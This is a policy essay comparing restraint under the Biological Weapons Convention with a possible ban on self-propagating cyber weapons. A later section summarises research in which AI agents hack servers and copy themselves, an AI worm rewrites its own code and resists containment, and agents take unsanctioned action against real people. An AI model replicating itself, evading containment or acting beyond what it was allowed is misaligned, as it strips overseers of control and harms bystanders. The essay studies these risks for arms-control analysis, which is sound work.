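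Some of the work was plainly offensive. Police who arrested Basson found a list of items supplied by Roodeplaat Research Laboratories, one of the programme's front companies. The items included cigarettes laced with anthrax and milk containing botulinum toxin. The report of the Truth and Reconciliation Commission, which investigated apartheid-era crimes, called these "clearly murder weapons", according to the text reproduced by SABC, the state broadcaster. Niel Knobel, the military's former surgeon general, agreed that such a list could not belong to a legitimate defensive programme.

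Basson faced 67 criminal charges in 1999, many of them unrelated to biological weapons, and a court acquitted him in 2002. An inquiry was still hearing evidence about him in 2026, according to Daily Maverick's *Wouter Basson could have been charged for atrocities* (2026). As far as the public record shows, no other government accused South Africa under the Convention while the programme was running.

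### Use since 1945

Japan's attacks on China during the Second World War are the only known large-scale use of biological weapons in modern times. According to Carus's short history for the National Defense University, almost all known victims of biological warfare were Chinese, mostly civilians. The uses he could identify after 1945 were no more sophisticated than German sabotage in the First World War.

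Cross and Carus say that Rhodesia and South Africa used biological agents against guerrillas. Several governments have also used toxins to kill individuals. The best-known victim is probably Georgi Markov, a Bulgarian dissident who died in London in 1978, apparently from ricin. Toxins suit an assassin because they do not spread from the victim to anyone else.

Individuals and groups outside government have had little more success with biological weapons. In 1984 a religious cult in Oregon contaminated salad bars with salmonella, sickening 751 people but killing none. Letters containing anthrax killed five Americans in 2001. The Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo gave up on biological agents and released nerve gas in the Tokyo subway instead.

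This record may omit some uses, because a small covert attack can look like natural illness. It may also include false claims, because governments sometimes invent attacks. Carus (2015), in *The History of Biological Weapons Use*, found that some supposed uses never took place or have little evidence behind them. The record is unlikely to omit a large attack, because an unusual epidemic during a war would attract attention.

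### Five explanations and four countries

People have offered at least five reasons why so few states built or used these weapons. The table shows what we would expect to see if each were the main reason, and the last row shows what actually happened.

| Explanation | United States | Soviet Union | Iraq | South Africa |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Little military value | Gives them up | Gives them up | Never starts | Builds none for the battlefield |
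| Nuclear weapons replace them | Gives them up | Gives them up | Wants them | Loses interest as it gains nuclear weapons |
| Too difficult to make | Can succeed | Can succeed, slowly | Tries and gets poor results | Tries and gets poor results |
| Moral revulsion | Gives them up | Gives them up | Never starts | Never starts |
| The treaty | Keeps its promise | Stops by 1975 | Is only weakly bound | Never starts |
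| **Outcome** | Gave them up in 1969 | Expanded in secret | Armed but did not attack | Made poisons for assassins |

None of the five explanations correctly predicts what every country did. The United States is the least useful test, because four of the five predict its behavior and it renounced biological weapons before the treaty.

### Little military value and the fear of blowback

Cross and Carus think low military value is the main reason most states have not pursued biological weapons. These weapons' effects are hard to predict and slow to appear, as White House staff noted in 1969. A contagious agent may also harm the user or the user's allies (blowback). Cross and Carus add that COVID-19 has probably made governments even less willing to release something contagious.

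This explanation fits the American decision and most of what Iraq and South Africa did. The commander of Iraq's missile force saw his biological warheads as weapons of terror with no military value. South Africa wanted poisons for killing individuals, so an army's doubts about battlefield use didn't apply.

The Soviet Union is hard to reconcile with the explanation that states kept the ban because they saw little value in the weapons. It prepared smallpox and plague, both of which spread between people, and it enlarged its programme even though some of its own officers thought biological weapons unnecessary. Soviet leaders may have seen more value in them than Americans did, but the explanation becomes close to circular if the only evidence for what leaders thought of the weapons is whether they built them.

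Cross and Carus offer a better answer by arguing that programmes often began without a serious military purpose. Influential scientists promoted them in several countries, including Basson in South Africa and Ovchinnikov in the Soviet Union. In Iraq, a university professor, Nassir Al Hindawi, proposed developing anthrax and a toxin as weapons in the early 1980s. In some programmes, officials looked for a military use only afterwards. Low military value may therefore explain why most armies did not ask for biological weapons, while an ambitious scientist with access to the leadership explains some of the exceptions.

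Their use of the historical record is less convincing. They argue that states would have used biological weapons in war if they had seen military value in them. By the same reasoning, nuclear weapons would have had no military value since 1945. States can refrain from using a weapon because they fear retaliation, and that fear may have restrained Iraq. Before the 1991 war, the United States warned Iraq of severe consequences if it used chemical or biological weapons.

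Low military value explains why most states kept the ban better than fear of blowback does. Blowback is a good reason to avoid smallpox, but a government worried only about blowback could have kept anthrax and toxins, which don't spread from person to person.

### Nuclear weapons as a substitute

If biological weapons are a "poor man's bomb", we would expect nuclear powers to give them up and countries without nuclear weapons to want them. The United States, Britain and France, all nuclear powers, did give them up.

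Iraq fits the second half well. It turned to biological weapons after losing a reactor, and Saddam wanted them partly to deter Israel, which he believed had every kind of unconventional weapon. But Iraq kept seeking nuclear weapons during the 1980s, so it probably wanted both.

The explanation fails for the Soviet Union, which had thousands of nuclear warheads. Smithson writes that Pasechnik's account in 1989 disproved a British and American assumption that nuclear powers would forgo biological weapons. South Africa is a second exception, since it built six nuclear weapons while Project Coast was under way. Project Coast's poisons included some meant for individual dissidents, and a nuclear bomb could hardly have replaced those.

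Cross and Carus reject the idea that biological weapons can substitute for nuclear ones. A weapon can deter an enemy only if the enemy knows about it, but governments with biological weapons almost always hide them. Cross and Carus regard the two kinds of weapon as complementary at best, and cite research by the political scientist Biejan Poor Toulabi that found no support for the claim that states use biological weapons as a stopgap while they work towards nuclear ones.

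Substitution also explains very little about why most of the treaty's members kept the ban. The great majority have neither nuclear nor biological weapons, and many have no nuclear ally to protect them. If biological weapons were an attractive substitute for nuclear ones, we would expect more of these countries to have tried to get them.

### The difficulty of making a weapon work

Turning a dangerous pathogen into a usable weapon is difficult. *Barriers to Bioweapons* (Sonia Ben Ouagrham-Gormley, 2014) argues that people tend to underestimate this difficulty because they focus on materials and published science. Much of the necessary skill is tacit knowledge, which people learn through practice and cannot fully write down. A programme needs specialists who stay together for years, managers who let them share what they learn, and leaders who don't keep changing the goal.

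Secrecy makes all of this harder, because scientists who are forbidden to talk to colleagues in the next laboratory repeat one another's mistakes. The Convention may therefore have reduced the danger even where a government broke it, because the government had to hide its work, which made the work less productive.

Iraq is the best evidence for this explanation. Its weapons programme had money, imported equipment and a dictator's support, yet UN inspectors concluded that it was years away from solving important technical problems. Its warheads would probably have destroyed much of the agent they carried or dispersed it badly. South Africa's programme produced poisons for murder but, as far as we know, no weapon designed to cause mass casualties.

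The Soviet programme shows that a state could overcome the difficulties, but doing so took decades and tens of thousands of people. Smithson writes that the programme turned antibiotic-resistant plague and anthrax into weapons, though Leitenberg and Zilinskas found no engineered strains in the stockpile. According to Smithson, funding cuts in 1991 stopped the work before the most novel agents reached production.

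The difficulty of making biological weapons explains why some programs achieved little better than it explains why most states held back, because leaders often learn how hard a project is only after they have funded it. Dozens of countries also have advanced drug and vaccine industries, and some, such as Japan and Germany, could probably have built a serious arsenal by now if they had wanted one.

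The trend since the 1970s also suggests that difficulty was not the main obstacle. Biology has become easier and its methods have spread to many more countries, yet the number of weapons programmes appears to have fallen. Cross and Carus use this to argue that capability alone does not create a desire for the weapons. Some researchers they cite, including Brent and McKelvey, think people have exaggerated the importance of tacit knowledge. If they are right, difficulty will protect us even less in future.

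### Moral revulsion

Many people find the deliberate spread of disease especially repugnant. This feeling may have created a taboo, a prohibition so strong that leaders don't seriously weigh the pros and cons of breaking it. The idea is older than modern biology. Francis Lieber's 1863 field manual for the Union Army said that military necessity did not permit any use of poison.

It isn't obvious that disease is a crueller weapon than high explosive. Eukaryote Writes Blog's *the germy paradox*, a series on biological weapons and the norm against them, suggests that neither scholars nor military planners have compared the two in much detail. A taboo can influence a government without resting on a careful argument, and the series points out that people's perception of the weapons may matter more to the norm than any real difference between them.

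Revulsion did not stop the programmes we know most about. American scientists worked on biological weapons for more than 25 years before Nixon ended the programme. A doctor ran South Africa's programme. Smithson reports that one Soviet scientist vomited within minutes of confirming his suspicion that his research was for weapons, and many others objected privately but felt unable to leave. Saddam boasted in private about how long his anthrax would last in the ground.

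People have long condemned poison gas too, yet according to Brown and Friedman, Egypt, Libya, Iraq and Syria have all used chemical weapons in war since 1945, Iraq on a large scale. Revulsion is therefore unlikely to be the main restraint on biological weapons, since leaders who were willing to gas civilians would probably not have been too repulsed to use disease. The main difference seems to be that gas can give an army an immediate advantage against poorly protected troops.

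There is better evidence that the norm affects how governments behave once they have a programme. According to Cross and Carus, only the United States and Egypt publicly disclosed a biological weapons capability while their programmes were active. They accept that this secrecy suggests that norms and agreements matter, but they doubt that norms explain the small number of programmes, because challenges to the norm have increased without a corresponding rise in programmes. Even a leader with no moral objection to the weapons may keep a programme secret for fear of sanctions.

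### The treaty itself

The Convention may have restrained states by giving officials who opposed a weapons programme a legal argument against it and by requiring governments to ban such work at home. It also made exposure more damaging, and a neighbour's promise not to develop these weapons may have reduced the fear that often starts an arms race.

The four countries give little sign of this. The United States had already stopped its programme. The Soviet Union expanded its own, perhaps partly because the treaty removed its main competitor. South Africa started one after ratifying the treaty. Iraq signed but did not ratify until the Security Council demanded it.

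The treaty's procedures also did not end any known violation. Cross and Carus attribute the end of the Rhodesian, South African and Iraqi programmes largely to changes of regime, although Smithson mostly credits UN inspectors in Iraq's case. After a defector exposed the Soviet programme, it shrank as the state collapsed and while negotiators were planning inspections under a different treaty.

But we are studying these four because they had programmes, which makes them a biased sample. If the treaty worked, it would have worked mainly on governments that considered biological weapons and dropped the idea, or never raised it, and those cases leave few traces.

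In Horowitz and Narang's data, 23 countries began pursuing chemical weapons during the 1970s and 1980s, while ten began pursuing biological ones. For most of that period, a treaty banned the possession of biological weapons, but no equivalent treaty covered chemical weapons. The difference could mean that the Convention discouraged states from pursuing biological weapons, but this rough comparison can't establish that, because states may have preferred chemical weapons simply for being more useful and easier to make.

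The treaty may also have made biological weapons less useful. Cross and Carus say that the weapons cannot work as a strategic deterrent because a state would have to announce that it had them, which is untenable when nearly every country has joined the ban. On this point, the norm is part of the reason for the weapons' low military value, though Cross and Carus present low value as an alternative explanation to the norm. A biological arsenal would have been worth more to Saddam Hussein if he could have displayed it openly instead of having to hide it.

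### When compliance is easy

In *Is the Good News about Compliance Good News about Cooperation?* (1996), George Downs, David Rocke and Peter Barsoom argued that high compliance with a treaty does not show that the treaty changed what states do. Similarly, nearly every driver would obey a speed limit of 300 kilometres an hour, but this would not show that the limit had slowed anyone down. The paper responded to scholars who had noticed that states usually keep their agreements even when nobody punishes violations, and had concluded that enforcement matters less than people think.

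Downs and his colleagues replied that states choose which treaties to write and join, and often choose ones that require little of them. Because of this selection problem, the treaties with high compliance may be mostly those that governments would have followed anyway. Downs's group measured a treaty's "depth" by how far it requires states to depart from what they would otherwise have done. A deeper treaty usually gives each member more to gain by cheating, so it needs a stronger threat of punishment.

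Cross and Carus give a similar account of the Convention, saying that states readily sign agreements outlawing weapons they consider useless or only marginally useful, especially if signing brings diplomatic credit. By that reasoning, we can learn almost nothing about the treaty's effectiveness from the compliance of a country that has no interest in biological weapons.

How much a treaty requires can differ between countries and change over time. The Convention required nothing new of the United States, which had already destroyed its weapons, but it would have required the Soviet Union to abandon a programme more than forty years old. It probably required little of South Africa in 1975, but by 1981 some South African officers wanted covert poisons, and the treaty did not stop them. In the confirmed cases where the ban conflicted with what a government wanted, it usually failed to restrain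 that government.

Brown and Friedman, however, found that the largest falls in the number of states possessing biological and chemical weapons came immediately after the relevant treaties opened for signature. The nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty had no such apparent effect. They conclude that the treaties played some role but do not claim to know what it was.

This is worth taking seriously, but there are several reasons for caution:

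- The data come from Horowitz and Narang, whose coding of some countries is doubtful.
- So few states ever possessed biological weapons that two or three decisions could produce a large fall. One was the American decision of 1969, which came before the treaty.
- Some countries gave up chemical weapons after the biological treaty opened for signature, although it did not cover them. Brown and Friedman take this as a sign that governments did not find either weapon clearly useful.
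- Cross and Carus count the most active programmes in the late 1970s. Possession can fall while the number of states trying to acquire weapons rises, but that would be a mixed result for the treaty.

Brown and Friedman warn that nobody has reliably estimated how many states would have had these weapons without the treaties. The number could be close to the actual one, as Cross and Carus's argument suggests. It could also be a good deal higher, because without a ban an ambitious scientist could have persuaded a minister more easily to back a weapons program, and the minister would have had less to fear from exposure.

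My guess is that most states kept the ban mainly because biological weapons had little military value, and that the treaty had a small additional effect, mostly by forcing programmes into hiding. The three countries that Carus found had considered a programme but did not go ahead are the best test of this. If their records show that officials cited the Convention as a reason to stop, the treaty deserves more credit than the four countries examined here suggest.

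## Do the same reasons apply to worms and AI agents?

The main objection to a cyber ban modelled on the Convention is that governments have far more use for hacking than most of them ever had for biological weapons. But a ban on self-propagation would still allow most hacking, so the comparison with biological weapons should cover only the cyber weapons that spread by themselves. How much a government would lose by giving those up depends on how well it could control them after release.

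### How fast a worm spreads

Epidemiologists measure how well a disease spreads by its reproduction number, the average number of new infections each infected host causes. An outbreak grows if the number is above 1 and dies out if it is below 1. Computer scientists use the same measure. *AgentWorm* (2026), a study of attacks that pass from one AI agent to another, calculates it by multiplying the number of agents each infected agent contacts in a round by the chance that an attack succeeds. An infected agent that contacts ten others in a round and has a one in five chance of infecting each would cause two new infections on average.

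Most estimates of how many people one smallpox patient infects, in a population without immunity, fall between about 3.5 and 6. If the number is five, those five infect 25, and the seventh round adds about 78,000 cases. Each round takes roughly two and a half weeks, so an outbreak would take about four months to reach that size if nobody tried to stop it.

The Slammer worm infected at least 75,000 computers on 25 January 2003, most of them within ten minutes. During the first minute, the number of infected machines doubled every 8.5 seconds, so each one was infecting about five others a minute, roughly as many as a smallpox patient infects over a whole illness. Slammer contained no instructions to damage anything, but its traffic clogged networks badly enough to put cash machines out of service and force airlines to cancel flights.

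Health officials can lower the reproduction number while an epidemic is under way. If it starts at five, they have to immunise more than four in five people to bring it below one, and with smallpox they have weeks to begin. Nobody could have organised a response to the Slammer worm in ten minutes. The only protection that helped was a patch that Microsoft had released six months earlier and owners had already installed.

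### What a government can control

Worms spread much faster than biological viruses, but a government can limit a worm's effects in ways that it could not limit a germ's.

Because a patch is itself software, a company can send copies to every customer within hours of writing it, whereas a vaccine manufacturer has to grow, bottle and ship each dose, and somebody has to inject it. But hospitals and factories often put off installing patches because a restart might stop equipment they need, so a flaw can stay open on many machines for months after the patch comes out.

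A program can also check what equipment a computer controls before doing any harm, and do nothing if it is the wrong kind. Germs are somewhat selective too. Wheat rust attacks wheat and not people, but it cannot distinguish one country's wheat from another's. A program's check limits the damage but not necessarily the spread, because a worm may still copy itself through thousands of computers without harming them.

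Finally, a government that releases a worm knows which flaws it uses. Brown and Friedman point out that once others discover a cyber weapon, its makers can tell their own country's defenders which flaws to fix. They say nothing as quick or cheap is possible with biological weapons. A government could even fix the flaws before releasing the worm. The closest equivalent in biology would be to vaccinate the whole population against smallpox in advance, which would take months and alarm neighbouring countries.

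Repairing a whole country's computers in secret would be hard, though. Most of them belong to companies and households, which get their fixes from the software's maker. The maker sends the same fixes to customers abroad, including the intended victim. A government could probably protect its ministries and some power companies secretly, but not its whole economy.

### Stuxnet, WannaCry and NotPetya

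Three well-known worms show how much control their makers had in practice. No government has admitted releasing any of them.

Stuxnet, which journalists and security researchers attribute to the United States and Israel, damaged centrifuges at Iran's uranium enrichment plant at Natanz. Outside analysts think Iran had to replace about a thousand of them. The plant's control computers were not connected to the internet, so the worm had to spread by itself, partly on USB sticks. Patrick Cirenza wrote in The Diplomat in May 2017 that it spread beyond the plant to computers in 155 countries. The security company Symantec counted about 100,000 infected machines by September 2010, some 60 per cent of them in Iran.

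Stuxnet checked for equipment like that at Natanz, and there are no confirmed reports of physical damage anywhere else. The American oil company Chevron found the worm on its own network and said it had done no harm. Stuxnet's makers therefore controlled the damage well but not the spread. The spread led to the worm's discovery by a small security firm in Belarus in June 2010, and experts around the world then analyzed it.

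In May 2017, the WannaCry worm locked people's files and demanded a ransom. The United States and Britain later blamed North Korea, which denied it. According to The Diplomat, the worm hit hundreds of thousands of computers in more than 150 countries, including universities and petrol stations in China. It also disrupted about a third of the health service trusts in England. A security researcher found a kill switch that slowed the worm, but within days other people had released altered versions that it did not stop. By then the victims had paid only about $50,000.

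If North Korea was responsible, it did a great deal of damage for very little money, and some of that damage was in China, its main trading partner. North Korea has few computers connected to the internet, so it had little to fear.

NotPetya followed about six weeks later. Western governments blame Russian military intelligence, and Russia denies it. The worm started in an update to Ukrainian tax software and spread to more than 60 other countries, where it crippled companies such as the shipping line Maersk and the drug maker Merck. It looked like ransomware, but victims who paid could not get their files back. The worm caused more than $10 billion in damage. Rosneft, Russia's state oil company, reported an attack at the same time and said it had switched to a backup system without losing production.

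Dubber and Lazar put the combined cost of WannaCry and NotPetya at more than $14 billion, and stress that neither worm could adapt to what it encountered. All three worms spread far beyond their apparent targets, yet none is known to have seriously harmed the country that supposedly released it. A government can accept this kind of blowback much more easily than an epidemic among its own citizens.

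Fear of losing control may still restrain some governments. The article in The Diplomat argues that states held back their most destructive cyber weapons in four conflicts between 2003 and 2016, mainly because they could not predict the collateral damage, particularly to hospitals. It acknowledges that they also wanted to avoid blowback and keep their capabilities secret. NotPetya appeared weeks after the article, and whoever released it was evidently willing to risk a lot of damage to bystanders.

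When a government uses a cyber weapon, others may get hold of it. WannaCry and NotPetya both used a break-in tool that the US National Security Agency had developed and that a group calling itself the Shadow Brokers had published in April 2017. The tool helped to shut down hospital departments in Britain, one of America's closest allies. This risk gives powerful states a selfish reason to want limits on cyber weapons, but it is a poor argument for a propagation ban in particular. The tool gave access to a computer but did not spread by itself. Other people built it into worms, so a propagation ban would have allowed the agency to keep it.

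### What AI agents have managed in tests

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced AI models, has measured several skills that an AI system would need to copy itself, such as buying computing power or passing an identity check. According to AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, the best model of early 2023 had a success rate below 5 per cent across 11 of these tests. By the summer of 2025, two models had success rates above 60 per cent. They were better at obtaining money and computing power than at installing themselves on a machine and staying there.

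AISI thought these models were unlikely to succeed in real conditions. The tests covered each step separately in a closed environment, with some simulated services. AISI says a model that fails some steps probably can't replicate, but passing them all doesn't guarantee that it can. Another benchmark, *SOCK* (2025), tested eight leading models on replication tasks in a controlled command-line setting and recorded success in 26 of 40 combinations of model and task.

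Neither set of tests provides much evidence about worms, because a worm has to break into other people's machines. Air, Volkov and colleagues (2026), in *Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate*, tested whether agents could complete the whole sequence of breaking into a server, copying a complete AI model onto it and getting the copy running. The success rates below exclude runs in which a model refused the task.

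- Claude Opus 4.6 succeeded in 81 per cent of runs and GPT-5.4 in 33 per cent. Both copied a freely available model, because they had no access to their own files.
- Claude Opus 4, released nine months before Opus 4.6, succeeded in 6 per cent.
- Four open models, which anyone can download, copied themselves in between 0 and 33 per cent of runs.

The servers were easy targets because each had a single simple flaw and no defences, and the agents knew in advance which one to attack. In one demonstration, a small open model started on a machine in Canada and copied itself to servers in the United States, Finland and India in under three hours, without human help.

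These percentages are success rates per target, not reproduction numbers. One of the open models succeeded against 19 per cent of its first targets, 9 per cent of its second and 6 per cent of its third, each with a different flaw. At 6 per cent, a copy would need to attack about 17 suitable targets, on average, to replace itself. A copy can run only on a server with powerful graphics processors, and Air and colleagues expect that the main obstacle outside the laboratory would be finding such servers that are both reachable and vulnerable.

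Guan, Blanchard and colleagues (2026), in *AI Agents Enable Adaptive Computer Worms*, partly overcame this obstacle. Copies of their worm on weak machines sent queries to an AI model running on a stronger one, so the worm could also run on ordinary office computers and smart devices. The researchers released it 15 times, for a week each, in a sealed network of 33 virtual machines. It copied itself to an average of 20.4 machines, or 62 per cent of the network.

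The conditions favoured the worm. The researchers had put at least one flaw in every machine. No machine had antivirus software or an active firewall, and each could reach all the others. The main runs also used a shared pool of processors, which probably made the worm faster. In a separate trial, the worm set up its own AI model on a captured machine in 69 per cent of 32 attempts.

Even so, the worm took about five days to reach half the network, whereas Slammer would have finished in seconds. Infections grew at a roughly constant rate at first instead of doubling, then slowed as only the harder targets remained. Defenders would have more time against a worm like this, but possibly not enough, since Air and colleagues cite a median of ten days for organisations to detect an intrusion.

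### Why an AI worm may be harder to control

Although an AI worm is slower than Slammer, its sponsor could lose most of the advantages that software has over germs.

The worm that Guan and colleagues built worked out a separate attack for each machine, so owners had no fixed list of flaws to fix. Three of its targets had flaws that became public only after its AI model had finished training. The worm read about them in public notices and took full control in 41 of 67 attempts. A sponsor can't repair its own country's computers in advance if it doesn't know how the weapon will get in.

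A sponsor also needs the weapon to stay within its limits. Several times, the worm rewrote parts of its own code after an attack or a copy had failed. The researchers had not expected anything within the worm's reach to contain it reliably, so they relied on barriers outside the virtual machines. A government that released such a worm on the internet would have no outer barrier. AI agents that do not spread have also ignored limits. In AISI's *Incident Report*, from August 2026, they took unsanctioned action against real people and organisations in 10 of 122 runs.

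Recalling an agent would also be difficult. According to Dubber and Lazar, defenders hunting scattered copies of an agent could never be certain they had found the last one. In the network that Guan and colleagues built, surviving copies could reinfect a cleaned machine. For now, then, a spreading AI agent probably resembles smallpox more than an ordinary worm does, at least for the government that releases it.

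### The objection that cyber weapons are useful

Brown and Friedman considered whether the biological and chemical treaties make a cyber treaty more likely. They accept that states will sometimes join a ban that nobody can verify. But they think states were willing to give up biological and chemical weapons mainly because those weapons seemed to have limited use. In their view, cyber weapons already work very well for many purposes and are still improving. They call this perhaps the single greatest reason governments are unlikely to agree on a cyber convention.

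*The Relationship Between the Biological Weapons Convention and Cybersecurity*, published in 2015 by the Council on Foreign Relations, an American think tank, raises the same objection. It lists law enforcement, counter-intelligence, espionage, sabotage, deterrence and armed conflict among states' uses of cyber tools, a range that few governments could have claimed for anthrax.

The objection is convincing against a ban on cyber weapons in general. A propagation ban would take away only self-propagation, which most of the items on that list don't need. An intelligence service that wants a foreign ministry's emails has to get into the ministry's computers and stay unnoticed. Somebody is more likely to notice a worm if it is on thousands of strangers' machines, as happened with Stuxnet.

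Hackers can also reach a very large number of organisations without a worm. In 2020, intruders whom the United States identified as Russian intelligence hid a backdoor in an update from the software company SolarWinds. Up to 18,000 customers installed the update, so the intruders did not need a program that copied itself from one customer to the next. From those customers, they chose about 100 companies and nine American government agencies to break into further.

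On this view, targeted intrusion could do for a propagation ban what nuclear weapons did for the Biological Weapons Convention. The United States gave up a weapon that was hard to control and kept one that served its purposes better. But some uses of self-propagation have no good replacement:

- A worm can reach computers that are not connected to the internet, as Stuxnet did. Weapons plants and military networks are often set up this way.
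- A worm can disrupt a whole economy at once, as NotPetya did in Ukraine. Separate break-ins on that scale would take a great deal of preparation.
- Dubber and Lazar suggest that a state might want AI agents that retaliate by themselves if an enemy destroys its leadership or cuts it off from the network. They expect this to appeal most to smaller countries that cannot afford nuclear weapons.

The ban is also difficult to word, because intruders inside an organisation usually move between its computers, and their tools automate some of this. A ban on every program that can move between hosts would therefore also prohibit much of ordinary espionage. The reply to Brown and Friedman works only if the ban is limited to spread from one organisation to others that the attacker did not choose. Even this narrower rule would probably have covered Stuxnet.

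The reply still seems mostly right. A large power would lose something under a propagation ban, but much less than under a general ban on cyber weapons. It would probably lose more than the United States did by giving up biological weapons in 1969.

### What better targeting would change

The reply depends on the assumption that spreading is a crude feature, useful mainly to people who do not care whom they hit. AI could make that assumption false. Guan and colleagues explain that attackers have had to choose between skilled teams, which can tailor an attack to a particular victim but are expensive, and worms, which cost almost nothing per victim but work only against the flaws they were built to exploit. An AI worm could tailor its attacks and spread cheaply. If it could also distinguish targets from bystanders, they write, states might use it for "persistent, selective access at scale".

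An intelligence service would find such a weapon very attractive, because it could release one agent, wait while copies spread quietly through a country's networks, and collect information only from the few that reached something important. The leading powers would then have a strong reason to keep self-propagation, the feature the ban is meant to remove. Brown and Friedman warned that a weapon that is difficult to contain today may not stay so. Biologists worked for decades before they concluded that blowback was hard to avoid, and research on software is far from a similar conclusion.

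However, better AI would also improve the legal alternative. An agency could run a thousand agents on its own servers, give each one a target, and switch them all off if something went wrong. Spreading would add little against targets that the servers can reach directly, but it would still help against isolated networks, or in a war where the enemy had blocked the servers.

Targeting may also be harder than it looks. An agent might correctly identify a military supplier but not realise that a hospital depends on the same system. The agent and its copies would have to keep getting such judgements right over many generations, mostly with nobody watching. Tests so far give little reason to expect this of current agents, but the jump from 6 to 81 per cent in nine months suggests that their present weaknesses may not last. Governments would probably find it easier to give up self-propagation now,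 while it still looks like a defect.

### Substitutes

Nuclear weapons are no substitute for worms, because a state cannot use a nuclear threat to steal a file or quietly slow down an enrichment plant. The governments blamed for Stuxnet, WannaCry and NotPetya all have nuclear weapons, though Israel has never admitted having them.

Targeted intrusion is a better substitute for worms than nuclear weapons were for biological weapons, and far more countries have it. The biological ban left states that lacked nuclear weapons with nothing comparable, but almost any country that can build a worm can also break into computers it chooses. North Korea has made far more money from targeted intrusion than from the WannaCry worm. According to the FBI, its hackers stole about $1.5 billion from the cryptocurrency exchange Bybit in February 2025.

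This part of the precedent therefore applies to worms too, even though the substitute is different. Dubber and Lazar are probably right that cheap and deniable cyber weapons give small powers unusual leverage, so some weak states might still prefer a worm for threatening a stronger enemy. Another drawback is that worms are closely related to their substitute, so a state that gave them up would keep the hackers and the knowledge of software flaws that it needed to build new ones. When the United States gave up biological weapons, by contrast, its nuclear programme did not help it to make anthrax.

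### Difficulty

Writing an ordinary worm is much easier than making a biological weapon work, which was hard even for well-funded governments. Robert Morris, an American graduate student, released a worm in 1988 that infected about 6,000 computers, perhaps a tenth of the internet at the time. A German teenager wrote Sasser, which disrupted airlines, banks and hospitals in 2004.

Brown and Friedman note that biological and chemical weapons cost far more to develop than a cyber attack and require rarer skills. Software also avoids some problems that held back biological programmes. It does not decay in storage, as the American stock of wheat rust did. A team can rehearse an attack on a private network as often as it likes, without worrying about wind or seabirds. A copied program contains most of its author's skill, so someone who could not have written it can still use it.

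A worm that damages only its target is much harder to build than one that damages whatever it infects. Stuxnet's makers probably spent years on it and seem to have practised on centrifuges of the same type as the target's. This difficulty therefore restrains careful governments more than careless ones, which is the opposite of what supporters of a ban would want.

Self-propagating AI agents are still difficult to build, but probably won't be for long. The smaller open models that Air and colleagues tested run on freely available software and processors that rent for one or two dollars an hour. But Guan and colleagues had to build an elaborate framework around their model, and have withheld the framework's details. When attacks failed, the cause was usually a mistake in the attack code rather than a poor choice of method. Newer models make fewer such mistakes, so this obstacle should shrink.

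Governments would also struggle to make self-propagating AI agents harder to develop. CFR points out that the licences and security rules for biological laboratories make little sense for technology that is available almost everywhere.

### Stigma

Cyber weapons do not disgust people as germs do. Brown and Friedman call them "elegant in use", because they usually achieve their aims without gruesome deaths and leave no images for television. States first banned poison and gas because they thought these caused unnecessary suffering, and that case is difficult to make against a program that wipes a disk.

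Jeffrey Biller and Michael Schmitt have argued that computer code is not strictly a weapon, because it causes harm only indirectly, through the machine it infects. Defense One's *Should Cyber Arms Be Treated Like Bioweapons?* (2019) counters that everyone accepts smallpox as a weapon, though it also does much of its harm indirectly, by provoking the patient's immune system to overreact. But the article argues that this similarity does not justify treating the two alike, because biological agents are banned for effects on human beings that people find grave and repugnant, and cyber operations had not caused that kind of fear.

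This still seems to be true, although worms have since become more familiar and AI agents have given people new reasons to worry. The United States responded to WannaCry and NotPetya with criminal charges and sanctions against particular people and organisations. A state that had released smallpox in 60 countries would have faced a much harsher response.

Worms might acquire a stigma if one killed many people. The laws of war already require attackers to distinguish between military and civilian targets, and The Diplomat argues for a cyber treaty partly because worms, like germs, may be unable to do so. Governments' habit of denying responsibility for worms could also be an early sign of a norm, but they would have just as much reason to deny it if they only wanted to avoid retaliation.

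Revulsion was probably not the main restraint on biological weapons, so the missing stigma is less of a problem than it may seem. Its absence would mostly affect what happens after a violation. The table shows how far each reason applies to ordinary worms and to self-spreading AI cyber agents.

| Reason for restraint | Ordinary worms | Self-propagating AI cyber agents | Why |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fear of losing control | Weakened | Carried over, for now | A sponsor can limit an ordinary worm's damage and repair its own machines, but an AI agent may find new ways in and change its own code |
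| Little military value | Weakened | Weakened, and absent if targeting becomes reliable | Most hacking does not need self-propagation, but isolated networks and mass disruption are exceptions |
| A better substitute | Carried over | Carried over | Targeted intrusion takes the place of nuclear weapons, and far more states have it |
| Difficulty | Absent | Weakened | Students have written worms, while AI agents still need suitable hardware and have succeeded mainly against easy targets |
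| Moral revulsion | Absent | Absent | Neither has caused the kind of suffering that people associate with disease |

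## When would cheating on an unchecked cyber ban pay?

Even without inspectors, there is some chance that other countries will discover cheating. An accident and a defector, for example, exposed the Soviet biological weapons programme. Whether a government would cheat on a ban on self-propagating cyber agents depends on how likely it is to be caught, and on how much it would lose if caught compared with what it would gain from the weapon.

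### The cheating condition

*Applications of Inspection Games* (Avenhaus, 2004) traces the branch of game theory that deals with this problem to studies that the US Arms Control and Disarmament Agency commissioned in the early 1960s. Its first example is ticket inspection on Munich's public transport. A passenger who cares only about money will buy a ticket if the fine multiplied by the chance of being checked is more than the fare. If the fare is 3 euros and the fine is 60, the company has to check at least one passenger in twenty.

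The same reasoning applies to a state that has signed a treaty. Let b be the state's gain from cheating undetected, c its loss if caught, and p the chance of being caught. A state that complies gains and loses nothing. In Avenhaus's model, which uses different letters, the state will comply if p is greater than b / (b + c).

His model leaves out what cheating costs the cheater even if nobody notices, such as the price of the programme and any blowback from the weapon. Call these costs k. The cheater pays them either way, so cheating has two possible results:

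- If nobody finds out, the state ends up with b − k.
- If somebody does, it ends up with −c − k.

Weighting each result by its probability gives an expected value of b − k − p(b + c). Cheating does not pay when this is zero or less, which means when

p ≥ (b − k) / (b + c)

Suppose that b is 10 and c is 20, in any common unit. If cheating has no downside for the state unless it is detected (k = 0), the chance of detection must be at least 10/30, or 33 per cent, to deter it. If k is 8, the chance need only be 2/30, or about 7 per cent. If k is 10 or more, a state gains nothing by cheating even if it is sure of never being found out, so the ban needs no verification.

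The cheater's own losses from using the weapon (c) have a stronger effect than the punishment, because the cheater suffers them whether or not it is caught. Doubling c from 20 to 40 would lower the required chance of detection from 33 to 20 per cent. A government that fears damage from its own worm is therefore much easier to deter than one that fears only sanctions.

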